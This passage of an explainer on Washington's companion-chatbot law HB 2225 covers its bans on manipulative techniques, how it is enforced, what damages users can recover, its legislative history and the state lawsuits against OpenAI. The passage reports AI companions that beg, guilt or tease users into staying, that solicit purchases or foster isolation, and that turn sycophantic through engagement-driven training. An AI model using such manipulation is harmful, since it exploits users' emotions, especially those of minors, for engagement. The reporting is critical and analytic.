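The law introduces the list with "including", so it is not exhaustive. CCIA objected to this in the original bill, which gave three examples, and warned that companies might decide it was safest to restrict minors or cut them off, even from services that benefit them. The final law gives companies more guidance by listing eight examples. BakerHostetler advises companies to treat behavior close to any of the eight as risky, especially when it recurs over a long relationship.

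Pincus wanted the list to include first-person language, such as "I" and "me", which he considered the most powerful technique, but the legislature did not add it. A plaintiff could still argue that the list's open-ended wording covers it, but a court is unlikely to agree, because first-person language is so common and the list does not mention it.

Three of the techniques are defined by what an output is "designed" to do. Nobody writes a language model's replies one by one, so an operator could argue that its chatbot's flattery was an unintended result of training. A plaintiff could answer that the operator designed the system and kept it running after learning what it did.

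#### Praise, reminders and romance

Ordinary praise, such as "Nice work, you found the mistake yourself," should be safe because it is about the work and does little to create an attachment. Telling a pupil in every message that they are uniquely gifted looks excessive. The law sets no limit between these two cases, so a court would probably consider how often the chatbot praises the user and whether the praise relates to what the user did.

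A plain reminder to practice Spanish is probably allowed, because the banned techniques all have to involve an emotional relationship. The reminder doesn't prompt anyone to return for emotional support, though it could literally fit the ban on suggesting that a minor "needs to return frequently", particularly if the app keeps a daily streak. It becomes riskier if it comes from a character who says they miss the user.

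The ban on prompting users to return could also make it harder to help them. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the app sends a notification the next day inviting them back to talk. Even if the operator means well, it is prompting a minor to return for emotional support. It would be safer for the chatbot to wait until the user returns and then ask whether they called the hotline.

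The law is harder to apply to romance. A chatbot that helps a teenager write a love scene between two characters isn't acting as the teenager's partner. But if it plays Romeo to the teenager's Juliet, it is arguably mimicking a romantic partnership, and the law has no exception for fiction. The case against the operator is stronger if the chatbot keeps professing its love after the scene ends. A strict ban would also block some helpful conversations. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues said that practicing romantic conversations gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

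A chatbot can probably say "I enjoyed talking with you. Good night!" even if it didn't enjoy the conversation, because the reply expresses no distress and lets the user leave. Adding "I'll be miserable until tomorrow" would make the reply one of the listed techniques.

The rule against encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents could be a problem for a teenager whose father is violent. Advising the teenager not to tell him something fits the literal meaning of encouraging them to withhold information from a parent. A chatbot could help them find another trusted adult, but the law does not expressly allow it to advise against telling the father.

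### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence of manipulation comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and people who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

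The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot, then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified 200 farewell replies from each app. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness.

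An experiment tested whether these replies work. 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Does Washington's list cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | No |
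| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | Unclear |
| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | Probably |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | Probably |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | Probably |
| Begging the user to stay because the chatbot needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | Yes |

The most effective reply, in which the chatbot hints at a secret, is the hardest to fit into Washington's list because it doesn't simulate distress or guilt. It might count as a statement designed to discourage a break, or as an unlisted technique, but an operator could argue that it appeals to curiosity and does not prolong an emotional relationship.

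According to the paper's abstract, manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×", which roughly matches the rise in messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the teasing reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote back to the others, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About 43% of those people answered politely and only 15% reacted negatively, while three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

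In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the teasing reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. In another, 1,137 adults read a farewell exchange and rated the app. Begging and physical restraint made them more likely to say they would quit, but teasing did not, so companies can't rely on complaints to reveal the most effective tactic. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarizes the research, reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting if they recognized the manipulation.

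None of the participants were minors, and none had a long relationship with the chatbot. Guilt had no measurable effect on how long they stayed, but it might affect a teenager who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

### Dependence among young users

Some teenagers seem to feel that guilt. Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. Another wrote that their character acted upset whenever they said they would be away. Users also described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and one had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

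These posts show what dependence can look like but not how common it is, because the researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They also inferred the users' ages from what the users wrote. Many posts also described benefits. One user had tried out different pronouns in a chat before doing so with people, and others objected to age limits that cut them off from comfort and creative writing.

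Section 4's ban on the eight techniques may not prevent dependence, because ordinary support can create it too. A lonely teenager can still end up talking only to a chatbot that complies with the ban. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that participants tended to express dependence after they confided in a chatbot and received support, and that later changes in its behavior could hurt them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found emotional effects among young adults even though very few of them used chatbots for companionship.

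### Why chatbots behave this way

Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, ads or in-app purchases, so the companies behind them benefit when people stay longer. A chatbot can also become manipulative without being told to. Companies commonly train language models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. They then train a second model to predict these choices and adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Because people often like agreement and flattery, the chatbot learns to provide them, a tendency called sycophancy.

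Product tests can have a similar effect. Suppose an operator tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with longer sessions. A version that sometimes begs users to stay may win, even though nobody at the company asked for begging. Operators can also make more direct choices, such as writing a persona that hates being alone or a notification that says a character misses the user.

Pincus's example in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony* is ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Pincus told senators that engagement then fell, and that OpenAI's chief executive later promised a version that behaved more like what people had liked about the old model. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI brought back flattery to win back users.

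The audit by De Freitas and colleagues doesn't settle the cause either. Flourish had no premium add-ons and no manipulative replies, which fits the theory that the cause is financial. But Chai and PolyBuzz both show ads, and PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative replies was more than four times Chai's. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

### How an operator could test for it

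An operator could run the same kind of audit on its own chatbot, using accounts it has marked as belonging to minors. Scripted users would say goodbye, ask to cut back, try to delete their accounts, mention plans with friends and reach the limit of the free plan. Two reviewers would check the replies for the eight techniques. The operator should include accounts with months of stored memories, because De Freitas and colleagues tested only new conversations.

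The test needs to be large, because finding no manipulation in 200 replies is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.5%, or 15,000 manipulative replies per million goodbyes. The operator could also measure how long people stay after saying goodbye. If that time jumps after an update, the chatbot may have learned to tease users with something interesting, a tactic reviewers could easily mistake for friendliness.

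### Should the ban protect adults too?

Pincus urged legislators to move the ban on manipulative techniques into a section that covers everyone. He cited a lawsuit over a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT told the man he could trust no one except the chatbot. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also asked for this change at the February hearing. According to Citizen Portal, he said his team's review of chat logs and cases had found severe harms among adults.

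Covering adults would also protect minors whose age the operator doesn't know, without requiring anyone to show an ID. The best experiments on manipulative replies to goodbyes tested adults, so the evidence that these replies work is stronger for adults than for children.

One argument against extending the protections for minors to adults is that adults should be free to choose the chatbot they want. OpenAI, for example, gives "treat adults like adults" as a reason for predicting users' ages. If the ban on mimicking romantic partnership applied to adults, it would outlaw a product that many of them knowingly choose. At the Senate hearing, another speaker suggested leaving adults for a separate bill because of a federal executive order on state AI laws. Pincus replied that other parts of the bill already covered adults.

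The argument about choice is persuasive for romance but much weaker for the other techniques. An adult can choose a virtual girlfriend without choosing one that makes them feel guilty for going to bed or asks for money to continue the relationship. The legislature could have banned those tactics for everyone and romance only for minors, but it kept the whole list in section 4, which applies only to minors.

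## Who can enforce the law, and what can a user recover?

Washington's attorney general and private individuals can both sue an operator that breaks HB 2225. But an individual must have lost money or property to sue, so a family whose child died may recover less under this law than a teenager who bought virtual gifts.

Section 6 of HB 2225 makes every violation of the law an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), Washington's general law against dishonest business practices (chapter 19.86 of the Revised Code of Washington, or RCW). Lawyers call this a per se violation, because proof that an operator broke HB 2225 is also proof that it acted unfairly or deceptively. *State Consumer Protection Law*, a legal handbook, counts more than 120 other Washington statutes that work the same way. HB 2225 contains no penalties of its own, and Section 6 gives operators no grace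 period to fix a problem before someone sues.

### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general can sue in the state's name or on behalf of its residents. *RCW 19.86.080* lets a court order the operator to stop the violation and return money it obtained through it. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money.

The state can also seek civil penalties, though none of that money goes to users. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.140* sets a maximum of $7,500 for each violation, plus $5,000 if the conduct targets or affects people because of a characteristic such as age. The extra $5,000 would fit most violations of the rules on minors. An operator that disobeys an injunction can owe up to $125,000 more.

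According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the legislature set the $7,500 maximum in 2021 at the request of then-Attorney General Bob Ferguson, replacing a $2,000 maximum that dated from 1970. The office must review every five years whether the amounts still deter violations. Its next review is due by December 1, 2027, eleven months after HB 2225 takes effect.

The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and the penalty section has no rule for counting them. Suppose an app fails to show one required notice to each of 10,000 users in Washington. The maximum penalty is $75 million if each missed notice is a violation, but $7,500 if the faulty design is a single violation. Counting each missed notice seems closer to the text, since the operator had to give each user a notice, but a court could still set a much lower amount per violation.

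### What an individual can get

Under *RCW 19.86.090*, anyone "injured in his or her business or property" by a violation can sue for an injunction, actual damages or both, along with legal costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The court may also increase the damages to as much as three times the actual loss, subject to a $25,000 limit.

The loss requirement also applies to injunctions, so someone who uses a free app and has spent nothing because of it can't get a court order against the operator, however obvious the violation.

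It is not entirely clear whether the $25,000 limit applies only to the increase or to the whole increased award. If a plaintiff lost $15,000 and the court wants to triple that to $45,000, the plaintiff gets $40,000 under the first reading and $25,000 under the second. Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* uses the first reading. The difference seldom matters for a chatbot subscription, because three times a few hundred dollars is well below $25,000.

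For small losses, recovering attorney's fees matters more than tripled damages. Few users would pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $100, but a lawyer may take the case if the operator has to pay the fee. In a suit by the attorney general, the court can award fees to the winning side, so an operator that defeats the state can ask the state to pay its fees.

A plaintiff does not have to be a user. A parent who paid for a subscription could sue, and so could a county or city that lost money. Under Section 6, a violation is also an unfair method of competition, so a company whose companion app follows the rules might sue a competitor that took its customers by breaking them.

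| | Attorney general | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Must prove | A violation | A violation that caused a loss of money or property |
| Court orders | Stop the violation, return money | Stop the violation |
| Money | Up to $7,500 per violation, plus $5,000 in some cases | Actual damages, which the court may increase |
| Legal fees | Either side may get them if it wins | The operator pays if the plaintiff wins |

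Under *RCW 19.86.120*, an individual has four years after a claim arises to sue for damages. This period generally pauses while the attorney general has a suit pending over the same conduct, so users can wait for the outcome of the state's case before suing. The four-year limit generally doesn't apply to the attorney general's suits on behalf of residents, according to Perkins Coie's *Business Torts* (2023).

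### Does HB 2225 provide statutory damages?

HB 2225 does not provide statutory damages, fixed sums that a plaintiff can collect without proving the size of the loss. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells companies that violations expose them to statutory damages, but Pinto and Nalaschi write that the law doesn't include any.

The text supports Pinto and Nalaschi. Section 6 sets no dollar amount, and the CPA's section on private suits allows only actual damages and the optional increase. Washington's legislature writes fixed damages into a statute when it wants them, as it did in *RCW 19.154.090*, on fraud in immigration services. That statute makes a violation an unfair and deceptive act, much as section 6 does, but it adds a sentence letting an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, which HB 2225 lacks. Fisher Phillips may have been thinking of the civil penalties,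 but only the state can collect those.

BakerHostetler describes the damages correctly and notes that California and Oregon do set a minimum of $1,000 per violation. But it cites the wrong section for the right to sue, RCW 19.86.093, which only explains how a plaintiff can show that a practice harms the public interest.

The difference is large for an operator with many users. If 10,000 people each missed one notice and none of them lost any money, a $1,000 minimum could in principle lead to $10 million in damages. They would recover no damages under Washington's law, because it triples actual losses and they had none.

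### What a plaintiff must prove

In *Hangman Ridge* (1986), the Washington Supreme Court set out five elements that a private plaintiff must prove under the state's Consumer Protection Act (CPA). Under section 6, a violation of HB 2225 meets most of them.

| Element | Who supplies it under HB 2225 |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Section 6, once the plaintiff proves a violation |
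| In trade or commerce | Section 6 |
| An effect on the public interest | Section 6 |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | The plaintiff |
| Causation | The plaintiff |

The public interest element would otherwise be an obstacle for someone with a purely personal complaint. Under HB 2225, the plaintiff can rely on the legislature's finding that these practices are "matters vitally affecting the public interest". Under the CPA, violating a statute that incorporates the CPA is also enough to meet this element.

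Proving the violation can still be difficult. A screen recording can easily show that a notice was missing. For many other duties, the plaintiff has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures, which will usually require the operator's internal documents and an expert witness.

### Why grief doesn't count

Washington courts accept small losses, but only if they are economic. An appellate opinion published by Washington Courts collects earlier rulings in which minimal expenses or a delay in receiving a payment was enough. In April 2026, Justice Gordon McCloud (2026) restated in *Montes v. SPARC Group* that the loss must be economic, which rules out personal injury, mental distress, embarrassment and inconvenience.

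This excludes most of the harms that worried the legislature. A teenager has no CPA claim for dependence on a chatbot, lost sleep or lost friends, and a parent has none for grief.

The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Ambach v. French* (2009) mostly prevents users from recovering medical bills under the CPA, even though these are economic losses. Teresa Ambach saw a doctor about neck pain and arm numbness, and he operated on her shoulder. She argued that she had paid more for surgery than she would have for another treatment, and that the extra cost was an injury to her property. The court held that a CPA claim fails when such costs result from a personal injury, because the financial loss can't be separated from the injury. An appeals court had earlier refused to treat hospital and rehabilitation bills as lost property. CPA claims for the cost of therapy after a chatbot worsened someone's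 depression, or of a funeral after a suicide, would probably fail for the same reason.

Chambers (2009), in a separate opinion in *Ambach v. French*, agreed that the CPA doesn't compensate personal injury, but stressed that it still covers unfair business conduct by professionals such as doctors. Becker (2013) applied a similar distinction for the Court of Appeals in the case of a patient who said advertisements had misled her about how quick and painless a cosmetic procedure called the Lifestyle Lift would be. The court decided that a jury might treat the price of the procedure as a consumer injury, even though she also said it had physically hurt her.

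In 2019, the Washington Supreme Court also limited *Ambach* in insurance cases, allowing policyholders to sue over benefits they had paid for but not received. Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act* explains that federal courts had used *Ambach* to dismiss claims that insurers wrongly refused to pay medical bills. The money a customer pays for a product can therefore be a loss under the CPA even if the product also injures the customer. For a companion app, that means money spent on subscriptions, virtual gifts and premium features.

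### What a bereaved family would use instead

A bereaved family would rely mainly on a wrongful-death claim, which compensates relatives for their own loss. The estate could also bring a survival action, a claim the person could have brought if they had lived. Either claim can be based on negligence (the operator failed to take reasonable care) or product liability (the chatbot was defective). Courts are still deciding how far product liability applies to chatbots. HB 2225 doesn't replace any of these claims.

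The law could still help such a family, because a Washington jury may treat the breach of a statutory duty as evidence of negligence, although the breach doesn't usually prove negligence by itself. The family could point out that the legislature required a crisis protocol, whereas without HB 2225 they would have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have had one.

The hardest part would still be proving that the operator's failure caused the death. An operator without a protocol could argue that a hotline number would have changed nothing. That argument has some force, because there is little evidence that chatbots' referrals get people to call. A family has a stronger case if the chatbot gave their child encouragement or instructions than if it only failed to give a referral. Families may also have less time to sue, because Perkins Coie gives the limit for negligence claims as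 three years.

### Three cases

The following cases are invented, but they show how much the type of loss matters.

In a hypothetical case, an adult pays $20 a month for a companion app, or $240 over a year. She often talks to it for four hours at a stretch, but the app never shows the three-hour notice. If she knew all along that she was talking to software and enjoyed it, the missing notices probably cost her nothing, and she has no claim. If she can show that a notice would have led her to cancel after three months, she lost nine payments, or $180. The court could raise that to $540 and would add her attorney's fee.

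A lawyer might want to combine her claim with those of 10,000 other subscribers. If each lost $180, the total would be $1.8 million before any increase. But people react to reminders differently, so the operator would argue that a court must examine each subscriber separately. Many apps' terms of service also require private arbitration and forbid class actions.

**A minor who bought gifts.** A 15-year-old gives her real birth date when she signs up. Over a month, her chatbot tells her 40 times that it can't stay with her unless she buys it a virtual gift, and she buys 40 gifts at $15 each. This is the strongest of the three cases because Section 4 names the tactic, she lost $600, and the messages plainly led to the purchases. A court could award up to $1,800 plus the attorney's fee. If she used her father's card, he lost the money and should bring the claim.

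The operator's best defense is that the chatbot sent the messages despite its reasonable measures to prevent them, which is plausible for one message but not for 40 to the same child. The attorney general could seek much more than the family could: up to $300,000 in penalties if each message is a violation, or $500,000 if the additional $5,000 applies to each one.

A 17-year-old dies by suicide after telling a companion app about his plans. The app's operator has no crisis protocol. His parents had paid $10 a month for the app for six months and now face $40,000 in hospital bills and $10,000 in funeral costs.

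The violation is clear. The parents can argue that they paid $60 for a service that the operator could not legally offer without a protocol. Triple that amount is $180. *Ambach* probably rules out recovering the $50,000 in hospital and funeral costs, and the CPA does not compensate them for the loss of their son. They could seek compensation for both in a wrongful-death suit, but they would have to prove that the operator's failure caused his death.

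| | Loss the CPA probably covers | Highest award, before legal fees | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $180 | $540 | Showing that a notice would have made her cancel |
| Minor | $600 | $1,800 | Whether the operator's measures were reasonable |
| Family | $60 | $180 | The other losses stem from a personal injury |

### Will many people sue?

The closest precedent suggests that private suits may be rare. Washington's My Health My Data Act, a privacy law whose main duties took effect in March 2024, relies on the CPA in the same way. Pinto and Nalaschi write that many people expected it to produce a flood of lawsuits, but that these had "yet to materialize" by March 2026. They don't explain why. A likely reason is that plaintiffs must show an economic loss, and a company can share a person's medical history without costing her any money.

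This is one law firm's observation about one statute, and people still have time to sue over early violations of it. Lawsuits are also more likely over companion chatbots than over health data, because subscribers and buyers of virtual gifts have receipts and lawyers are already bringing chatbot cases. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI alone. Those lawyers will probably add an HB 2225 claim to a larger case over an injury or death, rather than sue over missing notices alone.

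### The argument over private suits

The Washington Liability Reform Coalition opposed letting individuals enforce the law and asked Ferguson to veto part of the bill. In a letter quoted by Axios, it argued that the standards should come from agency rules or coordinated enforcement, because leaving them to private lawsuits "may create uncertainty for responsible actors" trying to obey the law. Ferguson signed the bill without changes.

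The coalition was right that the law leaves a lot for courts to define, including "relationship" and "reasonable measures". An operator may have to wait years for an appellate ruling, and trial judges can disagree in the meantime. Ending private suits wouldn't have fixed this, because the attorney general would have enforced the same vague words in the same courts. Clear rules from an agency would have helped, and the legislature could have asked for them while still letting individuals sue.

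Washington's governor can veto whole sections of a bill like this one but not parts of a section. Section 6 creates the enforcement route for both individuals and the attorney general, so vetoing it to block private lawsuits would have removed both. The state would then have had to argue under the CPA's general terms that each missed notice or absent protocol was unfair or deceptive.

While the bill was in committee, Pincus warned legislators that many chatbot companies would ignore the law if they thought they could get away with it. He argued that private suits were especially important because of "fiscal constraints" on the attorney general's office. He gave no figures, but his basic point is sound, because the office enforces the CPA against every kind of business in the state and may not notice a small app's violations.

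Still, private suits can fill that gap only where users lose money. They are a credible threat to an app that pressures children into buying gifts, but enforcement against a free app with no crisis protocol depends almost entirely on the attorney general, unless someone is hurt and brings a different kind of claim. This limit also makes the coalition's fear of lawsuits less convincing than it would be in a state with fixed damages.

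### The states' suits against OpenAI

Attorneys general are already using general consumer protection laws against chatbot companies. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states coordinated, but each filed a separate case in its own courts. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Platformer.

The states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win people's trust, and of misleading the public about its safety. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing information with their parents. Washington's list of manipulative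 engagement techniques covers similar behavior. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

OpenAI responded that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, though the states doubt it is any safer. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections don't work as intended.

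Washington did not join the eight states, although its attorney general, Nick Brown, has taken part in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Oregon didn't join them either, but it filed its own $2.035 billion case against OpenAI in Multnomah County on November 17. Oregon's Department of Justice announced the case in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. A federal judge returned that case to Florida's courts in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

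All these cases are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the states' laws. A large settlement is possible. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state.

Brown could bring a similar case under the CPA today, because it already forbids deceptive claims about safety. From January 2027, a case under HB 2225 would be simpler, because he would have to prove only that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and that OpenAI failed to do something the law requires, such as showing a notice. He wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI misled anyone. He couldn't use HB 2225 for the incidents in the other states' complaints, because they happened before it takes effect.

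## How did the bill pass, and what changed on the way?

Legislators passed HB 2225 ten weeks after it was filed. Before passing it, they replaced its definition of a companion chatbot and softened several bans into duties to take reasonable measures. They also voted down an attempt to stop individuals from suing.

### Two bills at once

Representative Lisa Callan filed HB 2225 on December 31, 2025, at Governor Ferguson's request and with 30 other sponsors. Senator Lisa Wellman filed a twin, SB 5984, six days later. Twin bills let both chambers work on a proposal at the same time, though only one bill has to pass. In his House testimony on SB 5984, Pincus guessed that the sponsors kept both bills active in case one chamber ran short of floor time, which is a real risk in a 60-day session.

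The main steps, from Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225* (2026) and FastDemocracy's log for the Senate bill, were:

| 2026 | HB 2225 | SB 5984 |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 | House committee hearing | |
| January 20 | | Senate committee hearing |
| January 23 | House committee approves a substitute | |
| January 30 | | Senate committee approves a substitute |
| February 12 | | Passes the Senate, 38–11 |
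| February 17 | Passes the House, 69–28 | |
| February 20 | Senate committee approves it | House committee hearing |
| February 25 | | Goes to the House Rules Committee and stops |
| March 6 | Passes the Senate with changes, 43–5 | |
| March 11 | House accepts the changes, 74–21 | |
| March 24 | Ferguson signs it | |

HB 2225 never had its own hearing in the Senate. On the morning of February 20, the Senate committee voted on it while the House committee was taking testimony on SB 5984, which did not become law. By then, the two bills were very similar.

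### Who wanted what

KPQ's *Washington moves to regulate AI chatbots* reported that Callan's goal was to protect children from harmful interactions with AI. Just before the session, Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) quoted House Majority Leader Joe Fitzgibbon on "really horrific stories" about chatbots discussing suicide, drug use and abuse with young people. Wellman told Sanford that states had to act because the federal government had not, and that she was glad a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation had failed.

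Katie Davis, co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, described manipulative chatbot designs at the January hearing. William Agnew and Jared Moore, researchers who used to work at the university, testified in February about the manipulation of adults.

The sharpest criticism came from Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association, who told the House committee that the bill imposed "sweeping liability on companies for human behavior they do not control". CCIA registered its position on SB 5984 as "Other", meaning neither for nor against. It warned that the threat of enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act could deter companies from offering chatbots in Washington, and that smaller companies would suffer most.

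Other business groups negotiated over the bill. Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) describes how the retailers' association worked with Callan and the governor's office to keep ordinary shopping bots out of the bill, and ended up neutral on it. By February 20, according to an AI-written hearing summary from Citizen Portal, Rose Feliciano of the industry group TechNet was telling legislators that the group would not oppose the bill, though its members still had concerns about private lawsuits.

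### Four versions of the text

The House committee replaced the original bill with a substitute on January 23. The full House replaced most of that text on February 17, producing what legislators call the engrossed bill, and the Senate made a few last changes on March 6. The four texts from the Washington State Legislature differ most on these points:

| | Original | Substitute | Engrossed | Final |
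|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a companion chatbot | Three behaviors | Three behaviors | Able to sustain a relationship | Same |
| Notice that it isn't human | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always | Always | Always |
| Interval for minors | 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Minors protected | Those the operator knows about | Also users of chatbots directed to minors | Same | Same |
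| Claiming to be human | No rule | Banned | Reasonable measures to prevent it | Same |
| Manipulative techniques listed | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Duty on those techniques | Prohibit them | Prohibit them | Reasonable measures | Same |
| Medical disclaimer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Crisis referral count | Public | Sent to the attorney general | Public | Public |
| Exemption for education | None | Broad | Broad | Narrow |

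#### The substitute

Representative Brianna Thomas sponsored the substitute, which mostly made the bill stricter. It added one item, mimicking romance, to the list of manipulative techniques. It also required operators to tell anyone seeking medical advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional. KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law* describes that disclaimer as part of the law, but legislators dropped it in February.

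This version also defined "knows." An operator would have been considered to know a user's age based on "all information and inferences" it held, including an age stated in a chat it had a right to read or one it had assigned to the user for advertising. An estimate from an age-prediction system would therefore have counted as knowledge, but no company would have had to collect new data. Because the definition was dropped, an operator can argue that the legislature considered counting inferences as knowledge and decided against it. A plaintiff can reply that legislators may have preferred to leave an ordinary word undefined.

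#### The February rewrite

Most of the law's wording first passed in the Senate's bill. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026) already had the new definition, all eight manipulative techniques and the "reasonable measures" standard when it passed on February 12. The House adopted nearly the same text for HB 2225 five days later, though SB 5984 itself died in committee.

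The rewrite helped companies most through the "reasonable measures" standard, but a smaller edit to the crisis protocol also helped them. The first two versions required operators to prevent any content "encouraging or describing self-harm", which could have stopped a chatbot from discussing a memoir about recovery. The new text covers only content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. The rewrite also strengthened protections for minors by adding four techniques to the list: promoting isolation, encouraging secrecy from parents, discouraging breaks, and soliciting purchases to keep the relationship going.

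The exemption for business bots narrowed, then widened. The original bill exempted any system used solely for customer service. The substitute added the condition that the system neither build relationships nor simulate emotion. The February text was better for retailers, because a bot loses the exemption only if it does both. This change is consistent with Washington Retail's account of its lobbying, but doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it.

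The rewrite also restored the requirement that operators publish their number of crisis referrals. Under the substitute, they would have sent the number to the attorney general every year and published only their protocols. The attorney general would then have had every company's figure, which nobody will have under the final law, but parents and journalists might never have seen the figures.

In SB 5984, the Senate kept the clause exempting underlying general-purpose models, while the House deleted it from HB 2225. At the February 20 hearing, Beau Perschbacher of the governor's office defended the deletion as a way to reduce ambiguity, according to Citizen Portal. The clause was hard to apply because it depended on whether a model behaved like a companion, which the definition itself was supposed to determine.

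#### The last changes

One Senate amendment, by Wellman, produced the final text. Its main change was to the education exemption. The engrossed version had excluded both "educational entities" and "those used specifically for educational purposes" from the definition of "operator". The second phrase was unclear because "those" could have meant chatbots or operators. A company could have argued that a companion chatbot sold as a study partner was exempt, however emotional the conversations became.

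SB 5984 had the opposite problem, because it had no exemption for education. Danica Noble of the Washington State PTA and several high school students supported it at the February 20 hearing but asked for an exemption for narrow classroom tools. Two weeks later, Wellman's amendment added a similar exemption to HB 2225.

The amendment also extended the game exclusion from video games to any "gaming system or application". A help bot built into a console can now be excluded if it meets the other conditions.

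Finally, the crisis protocol went back to covering "expressions of self-harm", as in the original bill. The substitute and engrossed versions had covered "expressions of harm", which could have included a user's threat to hurt a classmate. Neither version specified what an operator should do about such a threat. The required referrals were to suicide hotlines and similar services, so the wider wording may have been a drafting error.

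The amendments' new definition and "reasonable measures" standard will probably decide more lawsuits than anything else in the law. Pincus called the amendments "relatively minor" in The Nexus of Privacy's *2026 Washington state legislature* (2026), and they did change little on protection for adults, which he cared about most.

### The attempts to limit lawsuits

Representative Barnard, the senior Republican on the House technology committee, made the main attempt to end private suits. Amendment 159 would have let only the attorney general enforce the law. Barnard argued that this would keep companies accountable while sparing the courts many weak cases. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote on January 23, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026). It then approved the bill by seven votes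 to three.

Barnard had also offered a rival substitute, and Pincus told legislators it would weaken enforcement. The committee never voted on it because adopting Thomas's version ruled it out of order. On the House floor, Barnard proposed three more amendments. The House adopted one and rejected another, and Barnard withdrew the third. FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* lists the amendments but not their subjects, so it is unclear whether the rejected one was a second attempt to limit lawsuits.

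Barnard voted for the bill anyway, in both February and March. So did Senator Boehnke, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, even though the Senate had just rejected his amendment to the bill's language on business bots. The right to sue evidently didn't turn either of them against the bill.

On February 26, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, proposed a compromise that would have given operators a defense if they took reasonable steps to give the notice, stop the chatbot from claiming to be human and refer suicidal users to help. The defense would not have applied to the rules on sexual content and manipulation of minors. It would have protected a company if a software bug caused it to skip some notices, and perhaps one that did everything else but never published its referral count. Operators could have used it against the attorney general as well as private plaintiffs.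 The legislature did not add it. In the last effort to weaken enforcement, the Washington Liability Reform Coalition requested a partial veto but did not get one.

### The Transparency Coalition

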